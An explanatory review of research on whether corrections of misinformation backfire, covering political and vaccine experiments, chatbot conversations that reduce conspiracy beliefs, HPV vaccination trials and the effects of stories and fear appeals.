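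People may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Swire-Thompson and colleagues expect this to make corrections look more effective than they are, which would hide backfires. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, a replication of a study of climate messages, raises the opposite possibility, that these guesses could produce an apparent backfire. The problem is probably worst when researchers ask people directly whether a message changed their minds. Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, had 100 Americans read a text about AI risk and say how it had affected their concern. He reported that 79% felt more concerned, but he had not measured their concern beforehand or questioned anyone who hadn't read the text, and 20 of the participants were his friends and relatives.

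Campaigners sometimes show people two or more messages and make them choose the most convincing. This *forced choice* measures which message people prefer, and they may prefer one that does not persuade them. A sceptic may pick the argument she finds least irritating and remain as doubtful as before. Some message always wins, even if they all backfire. The results can help a campaigner decide what to test next, but he can learn whether the winner works only by comparing people who saw it with people who saw no message.

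### A checklist for reading a study

- How did the researchers pick out the sceptics, and did they do it before the message?
- Did they randomly choose who got the message, and did equally sceptical people go without it?
- Did they measure a belief, an attitude or an intention?
- If they claim that sceptics reacted differently, did they compare the two effects directly?
- How many sceptics got each message? An effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 393 per arm, or about 200 if the researchers also have a good measure from before the message.
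- Did they ask more than one question about each outcome, and do they report how reliable the answers were?
- How many groups and outcomes did they test, and did they predict this result in advance?
- Did the sceptics have room on the scale to move in both directions?
- Did people state their own views, or only judge the message?

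## Whether corrections backfire in later experiments

Psychologists have proposed two ways a correction could strengthen the belief it disputes. People might defend a belief that matters to them, or they might remember the myth but forget the correction.

*Worldview backfire* can happen when someone's politics or sense of identity depends on a false belief. It involves the motivated reasoning that Nyhan and colleagues suspected in the 2014 trial, but here the correction strengthens the false belief itself. For example, an American who supports the invasion of Iraq reads in 2005 that the country had no weapons of mass destruction. He thinks of objections, such as that Saddam Hussein moved the weapons abroad or that the inspectors searched the wrong places. He ends up with more arguments for his old view in mind than before he read the article, and he is surer of it. Nyhan and Reifler (2010),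 in *When Corrections Fail*, took this account from earlier research on how voters handle unwelcome information. They expected that some people would resist the correction without becoming surer, and that enough clear evidence would eventually persuade even a reluctant reader.

*Familiarity backfire* can happen even to people who have no existing belief to defend. Suppose a woman reads a health leaflet that quotes the claim "the side effects are worse than the flu" and labels it false. Repeating the claim, even to deny it, makes it more familiar. A week later she has forgotten the label and the explanation, but the claim still feels familiar. People tend to mistake familiarity for truth, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*, so she may now believe the claim more than if she had never seen the leaflet.

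In an experiment, worldview backfire should show up immediately, and only among people with a stake in the belief. Familiarity backfire should show up after a delay and in anyone, but especially in older people, who tend to forget details while still recognising what they have heard before. Only worldview backfire would make corrections riskier with sceptics than with other people.

### The experiments that made backfire famous

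Nyhan and Reifler ran their first experiment in autumn 2005 with 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. All the students read a mock news article in which President George W. Bush defended the war in Iraq. For a randomly chosen group, the article also described the Duelfer Report, the official American finding that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction and no active programme to produce them just before the invasion. The students then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that Iraq had had such weapons but that Saddam Hussein had hidden or destroyed them right before American forces arrived.

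Students averaged 2.4 with or without the correction, as the statisticians Sainani and Nuzzo point out on their podcast *Normal Curves*. The famous result is that agreement doubled among conservatives. Among the other students, it fell from 22% to 13%. Only 33 of the students were conservatives, so the answers of about four or five people account for the doubling.

In spring 2006 the researchers repeated the Iraq experiment and tested two other corrections, this time with 197 students.

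| False claim | Students likely to believe it | What the correction did to their belief |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had weapons of mass destruction (2005) | Conservatives | Raised it, from 32% to 64% |
| The same claim in simpler words (2006) | Conservatives | Lowered it |
| Bush's tax cuts increased government revenue (2006) | Conservatives | Raised it, from 36% to 67% |
| Bush banned stem cell research (2006) | Liberals | No measurable change |

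The Iraq result had reversed within months. Nyhan and Reifler suggested this might be because Republicans across the country had begun to give up the belief, conservatives may have cared less about the war by then, and the simpler question left less room for argument. The wording is a plausible explanation, because a student in 2005 could accept that the Americans had found nothing and still agree that Saddam had hidden the weapons. But the researchers thought of all these reasons after seeing the result. They also looked separately at students who called Iraq the country's most important problem. The correction had no measurable effect on the conservatives in this group, but there were only eight of them, and the researchers admitted that the analysis "pushes the data to the limit".

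They ran one more experiment in 2006, on a claim about the war in Afghanistan from Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11*, and found nothing of interest. In total, corrections backfired in two of their five experiments.

Distrust of the news media did not obviously cause the backfires. The researchers attributed some copies of the 2006 articles to the New York Times, which many conservatives consider biased, and others to Fox News, which many of them like. The source made no measurable difference, though students may not have noticed it, since only the name at the top changed.

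Nyhan and Reifler concluded that corrections can sometimes increase false beliefs in the group most likely to hold them. Many readers took this to mean that corrections in general are counterproductive. Nyhan objects to that reading in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), citing as an example an ABC News report that people ignore facts that contradict their beliefs or twist them to fit.

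### Fifty-two issues without a backfire

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people and corrected claims on 52 political issues. They found no backfire on any issue. If two in five corrections backfired, as in the original experiments, they would have expected about 20 to do so.

Most of the corrections also worked, whatever people's politics. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) quotes figures showing that corrections measurably improved beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. Responses differed somewhat, but not by much, depending on whether people shared the politics of the politician who had made the false claim.

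Finding no backfire on 52 issues puts a rough limit on how common it can be. If more than about 6% of corrections backfired, the chance of seeing none in 52 would be less than 5%. The limit assumes that the issues were typical and that the experiments were large enough to detect a backfire. It applies only to political claims in the United States.

Wood and Porter counted a backfire only when people's factual beliefs became less accurate, so their results provide little evidence about the drop in intention to vaccinate in the 2014 trial.

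Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash*, tested more broadly whether people's views harden when they are given evidence or arguments against those views. They ran two experiments on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, and one on a nationally representative sample. They found no backlash, even in conditions that should have favoured it. This matters for campaigners because they often argue against an opinion rather than correct a fact.

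Nyhan and Reifler then ran another test with researchers who had failed to find the backfire effect. They corrected a statement by Donald Trump about crime, and people's beliefs became more accurate on average, whichever presidential candidate they supported.

### Whether repeating a myth makes people believe it

The evidence for familiarity backfire was weak from the start. Researchers usually cite an unpublished 2007 experiment in which some people read a flyer of myths and facts about the flu vaccine and others read nothing. One of the experimenters later wrote in a review that, after half an hour, people who had read the flyer thought less of the vaccine and were less inclined to get it. Sainani and Nuzzo found a draft of the paper in an internet archive, and its numbers do not match that account. On a nine-point scale, people who had read the flyer rated their likelihood of getting vaccinated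 at 3.2, and the others rated theirs at 3.1. The flyer group did rate the vaccine as less important, at 3 compared with 4, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sainani and Nuzzo could not confirm that the draft was the final version, but they thought the results were unlikely to have changed so much between drafts.

Some other reported backfires are corrections whose effect faded. Suppose 60% of people believe a myth, a correction brings this down to 40%, and a month later it is back up to 55%. Someone who compares only the last two figures will see belief rising after a correction, but it is still below the 60% who believed the myth before the correction. Ecker and colleagues say that many supposed familiarity backfires are of this kind.

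The best evidence that the effect is real came from *Misinformation lingers in memory* (Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala, 2017), a study completed by 120 students in Edinburgh and Naples. About 30 students read a booklet that set ten vaccine myths beside ten facts from the World Health Organization, and about 30 others read about unrelated medical topics. Two further groups saw charts or frightening pictures. The students answered questions about vaccines immediately afterward and again a week later.

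The answers about autism fitted the theory well. Immediately after reading, the booklet group believed in the link less than the control group did, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. A week later they believed in it more, by 0.8 points. This was a large shift for one booklet, almost as large as the standard deviation of everyone's answers.

Belief in serious side effects also rose in the booklet group, but not measurably above the control group's. After a week, these students were almost a full point more reluctant to vaccinate a future child, on a six-point scale. However, their reluctance did not measurably grow during the week, though it should have if they were gradually forgetting the facts. Pluviano and colleagues later reported a similar pattern of false beliefs among 60 parents.

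Ecker and colleagues repeated the 2017 experiment in 2021 with 380 British adults, about 76 per group, and found the opposite. People who read the myths-and-facts booklet believed less in side effects and in the link with autism than the control group did. Even among the third of participants with the strongest doubts about vaccines, those who read it worried less about side effects immediately afterwards. After a week the benefits had shrunk and were no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of tests. The booklet did not make beliefs worse at either point, and it made no measurable difference to willingness to vaccinate.

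The researchers added a group that saw only the myths, each labeled as a myth. If familiarity causes backfire, this version should have done the most harm, because it repeated every false claim and gave people almost nothing else to remember. It did no measurable harm, either immediately or after a week.

The new questions and a shortage of parents probably don't explain the failure to replicate. Ecker and colleagues also found no backfire when they analysed the three original questions alone, or when they looked only at the 110 participants with a child under six. Their participants were older than the students in the first experiment and none were recruited in Italy, but nobody has explained why a booklet would work on British adults and mislead students in Edinburgh and Naples. The original experiment had only 30 people per group, so chance is a more likely explanation.

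Ecker's team describes an earlier experiment by Swire and colleagues that was designed to make familiarity backfire as likely as possible. The researchers showed each false claim three times, included older adults and waited up to three weeks before testing some people. The corrections reduced belief in every condition, even when they gave little detail. The case for correcting a myth without mentioning it is therefore weak. Omitting the myth may also leave readers unsure what is being corrected.

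### When the belief improves but the intention falls

The 2014 trial became famous for finding that intention to vaccinate dropped among people who had accepted the correction. The large political experiments do not settle whether corrections have this effect. Nyhan and Reifler found the same combination again in *Does Correcting Myths about the Flu Vaccine Work* (2015). They surveyed 1,000 American adults in October 2012, 43% of whom thought that the flu vaccine can give people the flu. They randomly assigned participants to receive a correction from the CDC, a CDC text about the dangers of flu, or nothing.

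The researchers identified the sceptics beforehand with one question, which asked how concerned people were about serious side effects from vaccines. The 24% who were very or extremely concerned made up the high-concern group. The percentages below are the researchers' estimates.

| | No message | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern: believe the vaccine can give you flu | 39% | 27% |
| High concern: believe the vaccine can give you flu | 70% | 51% |
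| High concern: likely to get vaccinated | 46% | 27% |

The correction reduced the false belief in both groups, and the researchers detected no difference between the two effects. But it lowered intention only in the high-concern group, and that difference between the groups was statistically significant. The text about the dangers of flu had no measurable effect on beliefs or intentions in either group.

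This is the best support for the 2014 finding, because the same pattern appeared with another vaccine and another sample. It still rests on only about 240 people with high concern, roughly 80 per message. The researchers questioned people again in November, but those most worried about side effects had dropped out at a higher rate, so nobody knows whether the decline in intention to vaccinate lasted even a few weeks. The researchers also did not check who got vaccinated.

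Other teams have not found the drop in intention to vaccinate. Haglin (2017), in *The limitations of the backfire effect*, tried to replicate the flu-vaccine result and found no backfire. Reavis and colleagues, who had parents reflect on their values before reading a correction, found that the correction itself reduced the false belief and did not change intentions.

The best test of what parents actually do comes from Vermont. In *Evaluating the Effects of Vaccine Messaging on Immunization Intentions and Behavior*, Clayton, Flynn, Nyhan and colleagues worked with the state health department, which keeps a register of children's vaccinations. They invited parents by letter to answer a survey about vaccines. About two weeks later, they invited the more hesitant two-thirds of respondents to take part in an experiment. The final sample was 678 parents with 1,070 children aged ten or younger.

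The researchers randomly divided these parents into four groups. One read nothing, and another read the department's standard letter in favour of vaccination. The third read the same letter with a reminder that most parents in Vermont vaccinate, and the fourth read it with a set of myths and the facts that refute them. The parents then answered questions about their attitudes, beliefs and intentions, and six months later the researchers looked up the parents' children in the register.

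None of the letters had a measurable effect on any of these outcomes, compared with reading nothing. For the letter that corrected myths, the standard errors imply the following 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to vaccines (100-point scale) | +1.2 | −1.5 to +3.8 |
| Intention to vaccinate another child (scale from 1 to 4) | +0.07 | −0.03 to +0.16 |
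| Children with all recommended vaccines | +1.7 percentage points | −3.6 to +7.0 |

These figures are consistent with at most a small backfire on attitudes or intentions. Clayton and colleagues say they can rule out an improvement in attitudes of more than 1.4 points, but their own estimate is consistent with one of almost 4. The 1.4-point figure is much closer to the largest worsening that fits the data.

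But most of these parents were only mildly hesitant. On a scale where 100 is the most hesitant, a score of 6.7 was enough to put a parent in the more hesitant two-thirds, and about half of those invited scored below 17. Only 24% of the final sample had ever delayed a vaccine for their child, and 14% had ever declined one. Of the parents who received the first letter, 5% answered it, and the researchers suspect that people who distrust health officials were more likely to throw it away.

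Clayton and colleagues suspect a ceiling effect, which could hide a benefit but not a backfire, since these parents had plenty of room to become less favourable. The trial is good evidence that correcting myths does not put off mildly hesitant parents. It is much weaker evidence about parents with strong doubts, who were only a small part of the sample.

The second Vermont trial involved parents whose children, aged 8 or 20 months, were overdue for vaccines. The health department sent each household the standard letter or one of the two longer versions. The researchers had planned to check the register after six months, but the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted doctor visits, so they stopped after one to four months with data on 618 children.

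Correcting myths again made no measurable difference. Compared with the standard letter, the share of children with all their vaccines was 5.5 percentage points lower (interval about −13 to +2), but the average share of recommended doses that children had received was 4.5 points higher (interval −1 to +10). Both differences could easily be due to chance.

This trial can't show whether the letters as a whole helped or backfired, because every household got one. The parents also weren't all sceptics. A child can fall behind because a parent forgot an appointment or couldn't get time off work, and that parent may not believe any myth that needs correcting.

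### How often corrections backfire and how long they help

Nyhan, who helped make the idea of backfire effects famous, now calls them "extremely rare in practice". Experiments on factual beliefs support him. The reports of backfire come from small samples or subgroups, and much larger experiments have found none.

There is less evidence on whether corrections reduce people's intention to vaccinate. Nyhan and Reifler found a drop among sceptics with two different vaccines, but other researchers looked for one and did not find it. The drop may have been a chance result in small groups, or it may occur only in people with stronger doubts than most later studies included. Campaigners have no good reason to expect it, but if their audience is strongly opposed, it would be sensible to run a trial with a comparison group before a large campaign.

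Corrections usually make beliefs modestly more accurate. Nyhan cites *meta-analyses*, which pool the results of many experiments, that found corrections moderately effective. The effects are smaller for real political issues, and the averages may be too high because journals are more likely to publish studies that found an effect. In the flu-vaccine experiment, for example, the correction persuaded many worried people, but about half of the high-concern group still believed the myth minutes after reading that it was false.

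Researchers have not established how quickly the benefits of corrections fade. In the British replication, they had weakened within a week, but in the experiments that included the claim about Marmite, corrections still made a difference after three weeks. According to Nyhan, the effects sometimes last for weeks but often fade, and people drift back to their earlier beliefs or to those that suit their political side.

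The effect of a correction can fade faster when politicians repeat the false claim. In April 2011 Barack Obama released his full birth certificate to answer the rumour that he was born outside the United States. More Americans then said that he was born in the country, but by 2012 the figure had fallen back to its earlier level. A health department that corrects a myth once, while activists repeat it every week, will probably see a similar decline.

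Many corrections also never reach the people who need them. Nyhan describes a study of Americans' web browsing in the weeks before the 2016 election. Of the people who visited an untrustworthy website and read an article that fact-checkers had examined, only 3% also read the fact-check. He thinks false beliefs survive less because corrections backfire than because corrections reach few people, their effects fade and politicians repeat the false claims. In 2015, twelve years after the invasion of Iraq, 42% of Americans still believed that American troops had found weapons of mass destruction there.

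## Why a corrected belief often leaves the decision unchanged

People who issue corrections usually want to change more than beliefs. A health department, for example, wants parents to vaccinate their children. A mother who reads that the measles vaccine does not cause autism may accept it (belief), but she then has to think better of the vaccine (attitude), decide to have her son vaccinated (intention), and book the appointment and take him there (action). The correction's effect can shrink at every step.

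Suppose parents' belief about autism carries 20% of their attitude to the vaccine, in the sense that moving the belief by one standard deviation moves the attitude by 0.2. A fairly strong correction might shift the belief by 0.4 standard deviations. The attitude then moves by only

0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08

standard deviations. If the attitude in turn carries half of the intention, the intention moves by 0.04.

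Researchers will rarely detect such small changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, they need about 2,450 people in each group, and for 0.04 they need about 9,800. The Vermont survey experiment had about 170 parents in each group, and Clayton and colleagues recommend larger samples for detecting small effects. When researchers report that a correction changed a belief but not an intention, the intention may have improved too little to detect.

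Even 20% may be too high. Some parents may believe that vaccines cause autism because they already distrusted vaccines for other reasons. Correcting the belief would then leave their distrust unchanged.

This arithmetic predicts a tiny rise in intention to vaccinate, so it cannot explain the result of the 2014 trial. Among the parents least favourable to vaccines, the share who were very likely to vaccinate fell from 70% to 45%. If that fall was real, the correction must have done something besides remove a false belief.

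### Where the effect gets lost

Often the corrected belief was not the reason for the attitude. Trump's supporters accepted the correction of his 2016 claim about crime but did not measurably change their opinion of him, and Nyhan, Reifler and their colleagues concluded that fact-checks often do little to change votes. This is not necessarily irrational, because a woman who likes Trump's tax policy can accept that he was wrong about crime and still prefer him to Hillary Clinton.

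People's attitudes can also change without their misconceptions changing. In *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues*, students talked to ChatGPT about flu vaccination and climate change. After discussing the vaccine, they had fewer misconceptions and viewed it more favorably. After discussing climate change, they supported action more, but their misconceptions had not changed on average. Both results compare students before and after the conversations, so ChatGPT may not have caused all of the change.

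A correction has a better chance of changing an attitude that rests directly on the false belief, such as dislike of a group because you think it is plotting against you. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, studied 1,224 people who believed such theories. Talking with an AI that argued against the theory weakened their belief, and those who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews came to see them more favourably.

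Someone can also give up one objection and adopt another. Nyhan and colleagues suspected in 2014 that the parents had done this. To test for it, researchers have to ask about many objections and check whether some grow stronger as the corrected one weakens.

Distrust of the source can prevent a correction from changing even the belief. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) showed people a false claim about gun control and then a correction from an automated fact-checker. People still believed the claim more if it suited their existing views, but this effect was smaller if the researchers had told them that the fact-checker was 97% accurate. Their existing views also influenced how reliable they thought the fact-checker was. Distrust may therefore be a reaction to an unwelcome correction as well as a reason for rejecting it.

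Other people agree with everything and still do nothing, because the matter doesn't seem urgent or they forget. Clayton and colleagues cite a study in which Louisiana's health department sent elderly people postcards reminding them to get their vaccines. Vaccination rates rose slightly, and the people who responded had probably needed a reminder more than persuading.

### Answering a person's own reasons

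A campaigner who knows why someone objects is less likely to correct a belief that isn't behind the objection. Some health workers find out through *motivational interviewing*, a counselling method developed by the psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick. Before offering any evidence, a nurse who uses it asks a mother what she has heard about the vaccine and what worries her, listens, and asks whether she may share some information. She addresses the mother's worry and asks what she makes of the answer, which gives the mother a chance to raise her next objection. The nurse also asks what good the mother thinks the vaccine might do, hoping she will find her own reasons more convincing than a stranger's.

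The method takes time and skill, and no nurse can know the evidence on everything a parent may have read online. Language models can produce a detailed answer to almost any objection within seconds. In 2024, researchers used this ability to test tailored corrections on some of the people who seemed least likely to accept them.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and give their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarised each theory in a sentence, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that it was true. The researchers kept only people who answered 50 or more.

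They randomly assigned some of these believers to three rounds of conversation with the AI about their theory. They gave the AI each believer's own evidence and told it to argue against that evidence. The others talked to the AI about a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. The conversations took 8.4 minutes on average, and then everyone rated their theory again.

In both experiments, the effect on belief was very large for such a short conversation. In the first, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who had discussed their theory than in the control group, or 1.15 standard deviations. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points, or 0.79 standard deviations.

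In the first experiment, 27.4% of those who argued with the AI ended up rating their belief below 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Nearly three-quarters of the AI group still thought their theory at least as likely as not. In the Science News article *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, Robbie Sutton, a psychologist who studies conspiracy theories, said that the longings behind such beliefs remain. He compared the theories to junk food, which leaves people hungry.

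The researchers questioned participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and the effect had not measurably faded. About 14% did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the average effect would have been 12.7 points.

The conversations worked less well on people who said the theory was important to their view of the world. Among those who called it extremely important, belief still fell by 5.8 points more than in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4), though the true effect could be close to zero. Among people who believed almost all of 15 other conspiracy theories, the effect was 9.1 points (interval 2.7 to 15.4). People who trusted AI or institutions more also changed their minds more, but even those with minimal trust in AI had an estimated typical drop of about 10 points.

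The journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about the study in 2026 after the researchers reported errors in their public dataset and inconsistent screening of participants, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The researchers published corrected data that September in *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now include 2,044 believers, down from 2,190 in the original article, and the average reduction in belief is still about 20%. The more detailed figures above come from the original article and may change slightly. Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

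### Why the conversations worked

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) then tested which part of the conversation mattered by changing one feature at a time in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. They told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and others that they were about to have a debate. In other versions, the AI wrote answers half as long, informed people without trying to persuade them, or sent a single message about the person's own theory instead of having a conversation. None of these changes substantially reduced the effect.

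The effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without evidence or arguments. The AI still told them that the theory was false, so a friendly, fluent denial was not enough to produce the full effect. The single-message result is the most useful for campaigners, because they can write a tailored letter to far more people than they can talk to.

*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested, with 955 participants, whether people were simply deferring to a machine. They were not: Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports that beliefs changed whether people saw the AI as a machine or as a person. Costello and colleagues suggest that humans could be about as persuasive with equally good evidence to hand.

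Costello and colleagues' analysis of conversations with an AI chatbot raises some doubt about whether the sympathetic side of motivational interviewing changes beliefs. Bigger drops in belief were associated with factual argument, not with rapport, storytelling or empathy. But the AI may have offered more sympathy to people who were already resisting, which would make sympathy look useless. A few minutes with a chatbot is also a poor substitute for a mother's talk with a nurse she has known for years.

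### Chatbots and vaccine-hesitant parents

The conspiracy experiments mainly measured beliefs. Researchers have since tested how chatbots affect a practical decision, whether to vaccinate children against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer. For *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children were not vaccinated, as far as they knew. The parents rated their likelihood of vaccinating within a year at an average of 27 out of 100, which made them much more reluctant than the parents in the Vermont trial.

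About a week after a first survey, some parents read about 600 words of official health material and others chatted with GPT-4o, in both cases for at least three minutes. The researchers had told the chatbot each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. One version of it wrote in its usual style, often with long paragraphs and bullet points, and the other used no more than three sentences at a time. A fourth group got no message. The table shows the effects on intention to vaccinate, in standard deviations, compared with the group that got no message.

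| What parents got | Straight afterwards | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| Official health material | 0.53 (0.36–0.70) | 0.17 (0.06–0.28) |
| Chatbot, usual style | 0.48 (0.30–0.65) | No effect detected |
| Chatbot, short messages | 0.33 (0.17–0.49) | No effect detected |

The ordinary leaflet did at least as well as the chatbot at first and was the only message with a detectable effect after 45 days. Chatbot users were more likely to leave before answering the question about intention. In each chatbot group, more than 30 parents opened the second survey but never answered it, compared with about 10 in each of the other groups. Parents who dropped out were slightly more hesitant on average, so the chatbot may have put off some of the people it was meant to persuade.

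None of the messages backfired, and the researchers did not detect any difference in effect between parents with different starting beliefs. They also asked parents how much each of 13 reasons for not vaccinating mattered, and all three messages lowered the average rating. This is evidence against parents simply replacing one reason with another, which should have kept the average from falling. Parents could still have turned to an objection that was not on the list.

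Higher intentions did not lead to more vaccinations. Parents in the message groups were no more likely than the others to report after 15 or 45 days that their child had been vaccinated. They also did not click more often on a link for booking a vaccination, and they were no more willing to donate to a vaccination charity. Sehgal and colleagues point out that 45 days may be too short to arrange a vaccination, and that their trial was smaller than planned.

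In an earlier trial, *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent*, conversations with GPT-4 Turbo raised parents' intention to vaccinate their children against HPV more than a CDC brochure did. But as Sehgal and colleagues note, parents spent much longer with the chatbot than with the brochure, and the researchers measured intention only in the same session.

In a Chinese trial, a chatbot got more parents to act on HPV vaccination, although it did not make them measurably more willing to vaccinate. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, randomly split 180 school classes in half. Parents of girls in one half could use a vaccine chatbot for two weeks, while the others got only the usual local vaccination campaign. The final analysis covered 2,671 parents.

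| After two weeks | Chatbot | Usual campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to vaccinate their daughter | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Asked a health professional about the vaccine | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| Had booked or received the vaccine | 7.1% | 1.8% |

More than two-thirds of the parents in the comparison group were willing to vaccinate, but fewer than one in fifty had done anything about it. Most families in China pay for the vaccine themselves, and parents may not know where to get it or which type to choose. Nearly nine in ten chatbot users asked about safety and side effects, and many also asked about costs, appointments and availability. The chatbot probably did more to help willing parents act than to persuade sceptics.

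Of the 92 parents in the chatbot group who had acted, only 17 had gotten their daughter vaccinated so far, and the rest had made an appointment. The comparison group got nothing new, so the trial also can't show whether a reminder with a telephone number would have worked as well as the chatbot.

Parents may benefit from being able to return to information over time, even without a chatbot. *Tailoring educational interventions targeting parental vaccine hesitancy*, a systematic review, describes a trial in which Daley and colleagues gave pregnant women access to a website about vaccines. When their babies were three to five months old, hesitant women who used the website saw more benefit in vaccines than women who got only usual care. They were also less worried about the risks when the children were about a year old.

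### How far facts can move sceptics

Costello's team used evidence to shift the views of many committed believers, and the change lasted at least two months. But the participants were paid survey-takers who had agreed to answer questions, and the researchers doubt that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a debunking chatbot. Participants also got unusually thorough answers to their own arguments, which a poster or a standard letter can't provide.

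People who are open to arguments may still judge them badly. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) showed that AI can also persuade people of false claims. In the 2024 experiments, the 1.2% of participants who had named a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme, did not measurably lose their belief in it. This suggests that the AI's arguments were somewhat more persuasive when they were true, but the group was small. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that such conversations do not build a lasting ability to recognise false claims, so sceptics may need a new answer for each new argument they meet.

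There is much less evidence on what people do after a correction. In their second experiment in 2024, Costello and colleagues found that believers who had argued with the AI were more inclined to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. The researchers did not check whether anyone acted on these stated intentions. The conversations did not measurably reduce people's intention to join a protest in support of the theory, but few had planned to join one.

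Conversations can change behaviour when the persuader asks for something people can do at once. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. By contrast, a parent who decides to vaccinate a child still has to find a clinic, perhaps pay, and remember the appointment several weeks later.

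## What vivid stories and fear do in health messages

A mother can know measles is dangerous and still put off her son's vaccination because the disease seems remote. Health campaigners often tell such parents about a child who nearly died. A story might seem safer than a correction for a parent who hates being told she is wrong.

### How a story can persuade

A reader who is absorbed in a story has little attention left for objections. She might question each claim in a leaflet, but if she is waiting to find out whether a sick boy will live, she will probably read on. *Personal Testimonials and Empathy in Environmental Risk Communication* (Bartsch, Bürgel and colleagues, 2026) describes this explanation and adds that people are often less on guard against a story. For example, viewers of a television drama may not notice that its writers want them to drink less. In a *testimonial*, someone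 recounts what happened to them or to a person close to them, and the wish to persuade is often obvious. Listeners may accept this anyway, because a man whose roof blew off in a storm has an understandable reason to warn others.

People also tend to react more strongly to one identified person than to statistics about many, which psychologists call the *identifiable victim effect*. In 1987 the public sent more than $700,000 to the family of Jessica McClure, an eighteen-month-old American girl who had been trapped in a well for 58 hours. Charities find it much harder to raise money for preventive care, though the same sum might save more children.

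Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, considered four possible causes of the effect. First, newspapers and television had shown Jessica in vivid detail. Second, she seemed certain to die without help, whereas preventive care only lowers the probability of death. Third, she was already in danger, so anyone who refused to help could feel responsible for her death. Fourth, she was the only person in the group at risk, so saving her meant saving the whole group. This last cause depends on the share of the group that is harmed. If 120 people die in plane crashes in a year, they are a tiny share of the millions who fly, but if they all die on one plane, they are everyone on board.

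The researchers asked people to rate how important it was to save the victims in scenarios that differed in one of these respects. The share of the group that could be saved affected the ratings most, more than vividness did. A campaigner who adds a name and a photograph to a statistic may therefore gain less than he expects, though people might behave differently with real money than they did when rating imaginary cases. The tendency to favour identified victims may also be small in general. Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis found only a slight average effect, and when Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated a well-known charity experiment with a much larger sample, they did not find the effect.

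A vivid case can also make a danger seem more common. People often judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind, a habit called the *availability heuristic*. A father who has just watched a report about a child with measles may overestimate how many children catch it. Stories about harm from vaccines can have the same effect. Kuru, Stecula and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of scientific messages and narratives about vaccination*, give the example of Japan, where the health ministry stopped actively recommending the HPV vaccine in June 2013 after the media carried unconfirmed reports of harm.

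### How a story can fail

In the 2014 trial, a mother's story about measles raised belief in vaccine side effects, and the researchers suspected danger priming was the cause. Ecker and colleagues describe a related possibility, that people mistake the source of their feelings. If a father feels uneasy after seeing pictures of sick children and is then asked about vaccines, he may take his unease as a sign that something is wrong with vaccines.

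Other people notice that someone is trying to frighten them and resent it. When people feel that a message threatens their freedom to decide, they may become angry and argue against it, which psychologists call *reactance*. *Hesitant and anti-vaccination groups* reports on interviews with Israeli parents who doubted or opposed vaccines. Themes in the parents' views of how health organisations communicate included the strategic use of fear, a lack of transparency and conflicts of interest. A frightening story from a health ministry could confirm such parents' suspicion that health organisations use fear to persuade people.

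People may also avoid or dismiss a frightening message. *Appeal to fear in health care* summarises several such reactions, which the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described in 1953. Some people stopped paying attention, some turned against the person giving the message, and others forgot it, lost interest or played down the threat. Sympathy for a victim can also make people withdraw. Bartsch and colleagues cite research in which people who felt overwhelmed by someone else's distress were more inclined to leave without helping.

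A woman who looks away will probably keep her opinion. Resentment and danger priming are more serious because they could make the message backfire.

### An experiment in which fear worked

In *Countering antivaccination attitudes*, Horne, Powell and colleagues (2015) reported a much better result than the 2014 trial, using largely the same materials. They reasoned that parents with strong beliefs about side effects would resist evidence against those beliefs, but might be open to learning what measles does.

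The researchers recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. On the first day, participants rated five statements about vaccines from 1 to 6, including "I plan to vaccinate my children". The researchers randomly assigned those who came back the next day to one of three groups, then had them rate the same statements again. The final sample was 315 people, including 137 parents.

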